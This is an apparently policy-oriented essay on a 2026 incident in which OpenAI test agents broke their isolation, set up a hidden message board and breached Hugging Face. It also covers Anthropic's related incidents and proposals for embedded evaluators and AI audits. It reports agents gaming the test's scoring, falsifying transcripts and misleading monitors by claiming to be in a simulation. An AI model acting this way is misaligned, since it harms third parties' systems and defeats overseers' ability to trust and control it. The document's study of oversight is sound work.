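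The federal framework might not have caught the problem either. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, but GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed because it deceived people and exceeded its instructions. A regulator would have needed different tests or a right to see OpenAI's own results. A less cautious developer could have released the model despite the same results, and no federal law would have required it to show the government those results first.

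## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check tied to release would not have covered the prototype.

### What happened and how it became public

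OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. From 8 July they found ways around both limits and set up a hidden message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

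The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating but expected the scoring program to check how they got it. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

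The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, made the connection the next day, and disclosed the company's involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face published a 23-page report later that month, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

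### Why a check before release would have come too late

A government review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ending just as the breach began. The Trump administration approved the model on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, when agents were already using the message board. The review did not prevent the breach, and there is little reason to think a better one would have, because the review covered a model about to reach customers, while the prototype did most of the damage.

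The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. A reviewer who judged the finished product correctly could therefore have learned little about the danger of testing it.

Developers run hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A law that required more pre-release testing could lead to more tests like this one, so someone also has to check that the tests are safe.

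### What earlier scrutiny might have caught

OpenAI had warnings for about two months. Agents in training first left each other messages on 12 May. Later that month an internal team saw this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed a weakness and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

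An inspector could have asked which training runs and tests OpenAI monitored. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. Comparing a list of planned tests with a list of monitored ones would have revealed the gap without access to the model.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The earlier system would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It now requires monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes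 that the alert is false.

An inspector could also have reviewed the test environment. Giving agents large budgets to work on tasks that no model had ever solved was a visible risk, and OpenAI could have let them stop safely. But an inspector would probably have missed the weaknesses in the isolation, because OpenAI had tested it and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The inspector could more realistically have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, who would notice, and who had the authority to stop the test.

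After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. These incidents had a simpler cause than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test machines connected to the internet although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. An inspector could have discovered the connection by trying to open a website from one of those machines. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

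Earlier scrutiny would not have solved every problem. Anthropic reports that its audits before release did not indicate misalignment this severe. It also tested new monitors on the three original incidents. Those with access to the model's reasoning missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

The delay in understanding the problem harmed OpenAI as well as its victims. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A review of monitoring in May would have disrupted its work very little by comparison, although nobody could have known then how much harm it would prevent.

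### Three investigators and six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. This was a harm-triggered audit, but it was voluntary and its terms required OpenAI's agreement.

The investigators' seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six there, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

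The return visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and had spoken in some depth with nine researchers. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

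This was enough to establish which models took part, how the attack developed and how the agents cooperated. It also showed that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small trial, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scoring program, not people. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes.

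They also had far more material than three people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000, but paid no fee. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time. It had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have misled them.

The investigators could not query the prototype, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances. OpenAI had quarantined the prototype's weights and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The quarantine was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators without an important part of the evidence.

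The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well the company had investigated and responded. These exclusions matter more than the shortness of the visit. In the lender example, the threat of a late audit deters the firm because the auditor finds out what the firm knew when it took the risk. The equivalent here would be finding out what OpenAI did about the warnings in May, but the investigators had no mandate to do that, and the public account of those warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

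OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. Those details could matter because a model already doing useful work inside a company may have a different legal status from one only under test.

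OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the investigation by Goyal and colleagues as an outside review of how the models behaved. That description is fair, because the investigators assessed the models and not the company. The report says that OpenAI drew on the review for its own analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings of OpenAI's investigation. Goyal and colleagues call their work the "sole external investigation", but California's attorney general was also investigating.

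Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". It was quick, producing a detailed report four weeks after the agreement, and it gave lawmakers evidence that did not come only from OpenAI. METR's president discussed the breach before a Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The exercise is a much weaker precedent for establishing responsibility, because the company under investigation decided which questions were off limits.

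### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, on terms that look considerably better for the investigators.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Four incidents |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from the week of the breach | Include transcripts from outside the incident periods |
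| Access to the models | Could not query the main model | Anthropic said in July that it was discussing access to the relevant models |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

The table compares a completed investigation with what Anthropic has promised. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

Anthropic's research shows why access to the model matters. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It then reran Claude Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its July account had relied too heavily on what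 the models said they believed. Anyone running the same test on OpenAI's prototype would have needed to be able to query it.

Preparing for outside scrutiny was useful too. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, and with them the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

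Wide access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check how well the evidence supports those conclusions.

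### Laws written for products

Six months before the breach, Kwon and Casper warned that AI laws borrow too much from product regulation. Such laws are based on the assumptions that development ends before use begins, that the danger comes from outside users, and that duties can start when a product enters the market. But a company can use a model internally long before releasing it, often with fewer safeguards and more access to its systems than any customer would get.

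Coverage is the most obvious problem. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have officials test models for loss of control, but Kwon and Casper found that officials could enforce it only after a company released a system. The California and New York laws cover internal use, but California's reporting rule did not cover the breach. In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the research exclusion covers tests like OpenAI's.

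A second difficulty is that internal models keep changing. Customers expect stable versions of a product, which give an assessor something definite to examine. But staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems at any time, so an assessment may describe a version that no longer exists.

Regulators also can't see what models a company has before it releases them. An internal model doesn't bring the user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage that follow a public release. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

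The breach shows that this problem can also exist inside a company. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their agents were doing until 20 July, so a duty to tell regulators everything the leaders knew would have revealed little before then. A regulator would have needed to talk to the team that saw the warnings in May, or to require the company to have a working way to pass such warnings on.

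Even a law that fully covered internal deployment might have missed the prototype. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as the use of a working system within the company and distinguish it from development, so a model that OpenAI was only testing would fall outside their definition. A rule for hazardous tests would fit the case better.

Drug trials are a possible model, since companies have to send the FDA detailed plans before they test a drug on people. An AI developer could file a short plan for its hacking tests, covering isolation, monitoring and who can stop a test. One plan could cover a class of tests, because developers run so many that filing separately for each would overwhelm both them and the regulator.

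### Could existing law have been enough?

The argument against new rules is that breaking into computers was already illegal. Prosecutors can use computer-crime law, and victims can sue for their losses. Public officials also responded without an AI inspectorate. The Jerusalem Post reports that a coalition of states including Alabama wrote to OpenAI in August demanding transparency and accountability, and that an investigation followed.

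By Shavell's criteria, the Hugging Face breach is a fairly good candidate for relying on liability. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and OpenAI could probably pay for the damage. The threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to secure their tests, without a regulator having to decide how.

Computer-crime law is a poorer fit. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely targets intentional access without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this attack or known about it at the time. A negligence claim would not require intent, but the victim would have to show that OpenAI was careless, and most of the evidence is in OpenAI's own records.

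Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing they have been harmed and by whom. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and without Anthropic's search they might never have known they had a claim. A duty to report unauthorised access to other people's systems would make liability work better, whether or not a regulator inspected tests.

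## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They can read internal documents, follow a model through training and talk to the people building it, so they see more than any other outsider. In May 2026, two months before the breach of Hugging Face, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have spoken to the team that saw agents leaving each other messages. Anthropic announced its first standing arrangements of this kind that autumn. These arrangements are voluntary, and critics doubt that outsiders can hold a company to account while working there with its permission.

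### Promises and proposals in 2026

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety information was no longer enough. Anthropic had supported the disclosure laws in California and New York because it was still unclear what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. Amodei now wanted rules like those for aircraft, under which a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

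The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's own models that month showed why a developer might want such protections.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's accompanying summary, proposes limiting the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they could far exceed California's $1 million.

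The blocking power in these proposals applied to deployment, but by September Amodei was more worried about what happens before it. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face breach could do catastrophic damage. In the essay, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require this of other frontier companies. Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI.

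On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are to be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering binding rules. For now the accord is only "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary seems fair, since a company could apparently satisfy the accord with an auditor that it chose, paid and could dismiss.

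In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training as well as a risky release. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These ideas would apply earlier in development than the June proposals. A power to block training might have covered OpenAI's prototype, which was beyond the reach of a power over releases.

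| Step | What it calls for | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June proposals | Outside tests and a power to block releases | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law |
| Amodei's September commitment | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| Altman's promise | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own promise |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies, voluntarily |
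| Amodei's November principles | Embedded evaluators, limits on training and pace | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law |

None of these steps gives a public official the right to enter an AI company. A public promise still has some force, because employees and journalists can point out when a company breaks it. But a company can withdraw its promise, and is most likely to want to when an evaluator has found something embarrassing.

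### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access by 15 October 2026, when it published *An update on independent evaluators*. It said it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It could not publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

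Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. These details come from Anthropic's announcement, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* on a Ukrainian news site.

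METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

These terms are better than the ones METR accepted earlier in the year, when it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the conditions. Each company could withdraw without disclosure at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could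 not block the report as a whole.

That study was a useful precedent in another way, because METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases. It had access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change within months. Four months later OpenAI's agents set up their hidden message board. OpenAI had taken part in the study and the forecast was sound, but this didn't prevent the breach. Periodic assessments can identify a general danger without catching the particular test in which it appears.

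### What outsiders learned from the inside

The best evidence for giving evaluators deep access is a disagreement between METR and Anthropic about how to report one number. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions.

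Although the public statement was not false, a reader could have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below two, and only someone with the private report could have corrected that impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator relying on disclosure alone would have had little reason to ask about that possibility.

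METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

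METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on an estimate of about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

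This range is wide, given eleven weeks of access to confidential data. METR explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. The access removed outsiders' uncertainty about what the company knew, but left both sides unsure how to measure the speed of research.

The results also came late. METR published both reports on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models in the risk report. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously would have made in more than seven months. Evaluators already working inside the company could report sooner, which is a good reason to keep a team there permanently instead of negotiating each visit.

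METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from these reports, a much broader right than the categories in the October announcement. It is not yet clear how much evidence will remain unredacted under the narrower terms.

Reviews inside AI companies in 2026 also found gaps in the companies' own monitoring.

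### Paying for independence

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. By independence, it means they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard fairly well. It runs on donations and took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. METR publishes a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any it cannot remove.

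In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, more than half of what the FDA's whole device review programme cost in 2025.

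Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore strain Accenture's relationship with a company that is both its client and its supplier. Accenture has other business and would survive losing this contract, but its managers may still want to keep it.

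Anthropic admits the difficulty and says that pooled industry money or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. The FDA already pools fees from device makers. AI developers could do the same without waiting for Congress, for instance by paying a fixed share of revenue to a body that assigns evaluators to companies. Evaluators' pay would then no longer depend on pleasing a client, which seems more important than where the money originally comes from.

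There is also no agreed standard for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report, so two companies can both announce embedded evaluators and mean very different things.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks. The comparison leaves out the officials' legal powers. A bank can't remove these officials, and it has to answer their questions.

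In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues for giving officials powers like these over AI companies. Under this approach, which Wills calls supervision, officials can demand information and have wide discretion over what to do with it. Unlike an inspector with a checklist, who checks whether the company followed the rules, a supervisor can ask why a team restarted a test after an outage and insist on a change that no rule mentions.

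Wills sets conditions for using supervision. Supervision needs them because officials with wide discretion may favour one company over another, and companies can't know in advance what will satisfy the officials. These drawbacks are worth accepting mainly where the possible harm is severe and nobody can write an adequate rule beforehand. Frontier AI development seems to meet both conditions better than lending does. No one has managed to define a safe training run, whereas a lending regulator can state in a sentence what gap in approval rates it will accept.

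Nuclear power provides the simplest model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They work there every day, watch operations and maintenance, and can go almost anywhere on the site. The commission normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Plant owners fund the inspections through fees to the commission, which employs the inspectors and assigns them to plants.

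Large banks get far more attention from regulators. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) worked inside JPMorgan Chase. Banks pay for the OCC through fees, while the Federal Reserve has its own income.

The same report shows that a large team can miss a major risk if it looks in the wrong place. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion that year on trades by its chief investment office. Regulators had placed no examiners there, although the office had grown quickly and made increasingly large bets. Most of the 110 officials had gone to the departments they thought were riskiest. An AI company's riskiest work could also be in a project that evaluators don't know about. Almost no one outside OpenAI knew about its hacking tests, for example. Embedded evaluators therefore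 need a full list of training runs and tests, and the right to choose which to examine.

A nuclear inspector's job is also easier in one respect, because the inspector can compare what happens at the plant with detailed technical standards that the commission has built up over decades. In EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point about METR's arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

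### Assurance levels and what they cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors spend a limited time examining particular systems. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Readers can use the level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which they can't do if they know only that a company was audited.

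Each step up the scale requires deeper access. Black-box tests and a set of documents could support a modest claim about one model. A claim about how a company develops all its models requires access to its development process, including interviews and internal records. To rule out deception, auditors would also need a way to confirm that the records are genuine and complete, since a company that swaps a model's answers could also edit a log.

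Employee-like access does not reach that top level. Employees can be deceived too, and METR mostly has to trust that the data Anthropic shows it are real. But the access makes deception harder, because a company would have to keep a false story consistent across many documents and conversations.

Recent arrangements give a rough idea of the labour involved. The hours below assume a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

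| Arrangement | People | Working time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the breach at OpenAI, 2026 | 3 | 144 hours on site | The investigators' employers; OpenAI gave computing credits |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, 2026 | About 2.5 full-time | 1,100 hours | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free use of its models |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | 6 | Up to 12,000 hours a year | METR's donors |
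| Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant | At least 2 | 4,000 hours a year | Plant owners, through fees |
| Examiners at JPMorgan, 2012 | About 110 | 220,000 hours a year | Banks' fees and the Federal Reserve's income |

The short investigation at OpenAI ranks near the bottom of the scale for time spent, but not for access. METR's eleven-week study covered a single question and took about half as many hours as the FDA spends on one premarket approval. A team of six could cover several such questions a year. Such a team would still be about a twentieth of the staff that two regulators kept at one bank, and no one has shown how many people it would take to verify an AI company continuously.

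Unlike an audit triggered by harm, a permanent team costs money even when nothing is wrong. But most of the expense is in getting access and learning how the company works, so each further question costs much less than a new investigation would.

### Too few people and too many secrets

Hiring is a bigger problem for METR than money. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Yet it has had difficulty hiring even at very high salaries. The people who can judge a frontier company's training records are the people those companies most want to employ, and the companies can offer shares as well as pay.

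Placing six evaluators at each of five leading developers would take 30 people, which is probably feasible. Matching the staffing level at JPMorgan in 2012 would take 550. Using AI to read documents would reduce these numbers, though the investigators at OpenAI found that it can introduce errors. A company can also easily recruit evaluators who work inside it. A waiting period before they could take a job there would help with this, but it would make evaluators even harder to hire.

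Security becomes harder as evaluators see more. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

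METR limits the damage a leak could do by restricting who knows what. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a code name. Using Anthropic's laptops and offices should also help, since less material has to leave the company. However, researchers who can't discuss their evidence with colleagues lose a useful check on their mistakes.

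METR's dependence on the companies' goodwill is the hardest constraint to remove. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, although the public would have good reason to want them.

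METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution. But an official with legal powers would not have needed to offer companies a quiet way out. METR loses its access if it loses a company's trust, while the company can use another evaluator or none. A law could correct this imbalance by requiring companies to admit an approved evaluator and allowing only the regulator to remove one.

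### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Critics of embedded evaluators raise two different concerns, both called "regulatory capture." A company may shape the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors, or an inspector may come to share the company's point of view.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" in the first sense, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic does have something to gain. It already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs and more to those of a competitor that has none. A speed limit would also benefit a company that is ahead when it takes effect.

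Anthropic's thresholds address part of this concern. Start-ups would be exempt from the June rules, which cover only developers with large revenues or research budgets. The burden would fall on Anthropic and a few companies of similar size, which can all afford an evaluator. The thresholds do not address the worry about who writes the standards. If a law adopted Anthropic's current practice, including its list of permitted redactions, Anthropic would have decided how closely others may examine it. Legislators can adopt Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators but have someone else work out the details.

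Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the second charge. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR might have to withdraw from judging Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and concludes that the arrangement looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

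The facts in this criticism seem right, and the point about authority is the most serious, but the conclusion goes too far. An evaluator who had adopted the company's view would be unlikely to write that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, or to announce that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. METR's reports show that a friendly evaluator can be useful, but not what would happen if METR found something that could make Anthropic lose a major product.

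Replacing private evaluators with officials would solve the problem of authority, but officials could still grow too close to a company, since those who spend years in one make friends there too. The nuclear commission's seven-year limit is one remedy. Because AI changes so quickly, a shorter rotation of perhaps two or three years might be better, although each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. It would also help to have two organisations report separately on the same company, because either could expose the other's omissions. Anthropic is moving some way towards this, as it also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

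### A few insiders or many outsiders

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An accountant can check a company's accounts because there are settled rules for what the numbers mean, but AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass it.

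If the methods are unsettled, an evaluator's verdict rests mostly on judgement, and the public has to trust it. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop standards. A few insiders with full access would not serve this purpose if they could say little about what they saw. They could even hinder it if a company cited their work as a reason to refuse other researchers' requests for data.

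METR's study of Anthropic supports this worry, because its estimate depends on choices that experts can't properly dispute without the redacted data. Anthropic can reasonably withhold a training method to avoid helping its competitors. That reason is also convenient, because the secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

Outside researchers can test a released model in thousands of ways, and the experiments on access suggest that many queries are all they need to answer some questions. But they can't learn about an unreleased prototype or compare a company's public report with its private one. Embedded evaluators could spend most of their time on what outsiders can't examine, and press the company to publish anything they see no good reason to withhold. METR can apply some pressure because it is free to say that a redaction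 was unjustified, provided it is willing to annoy the company.
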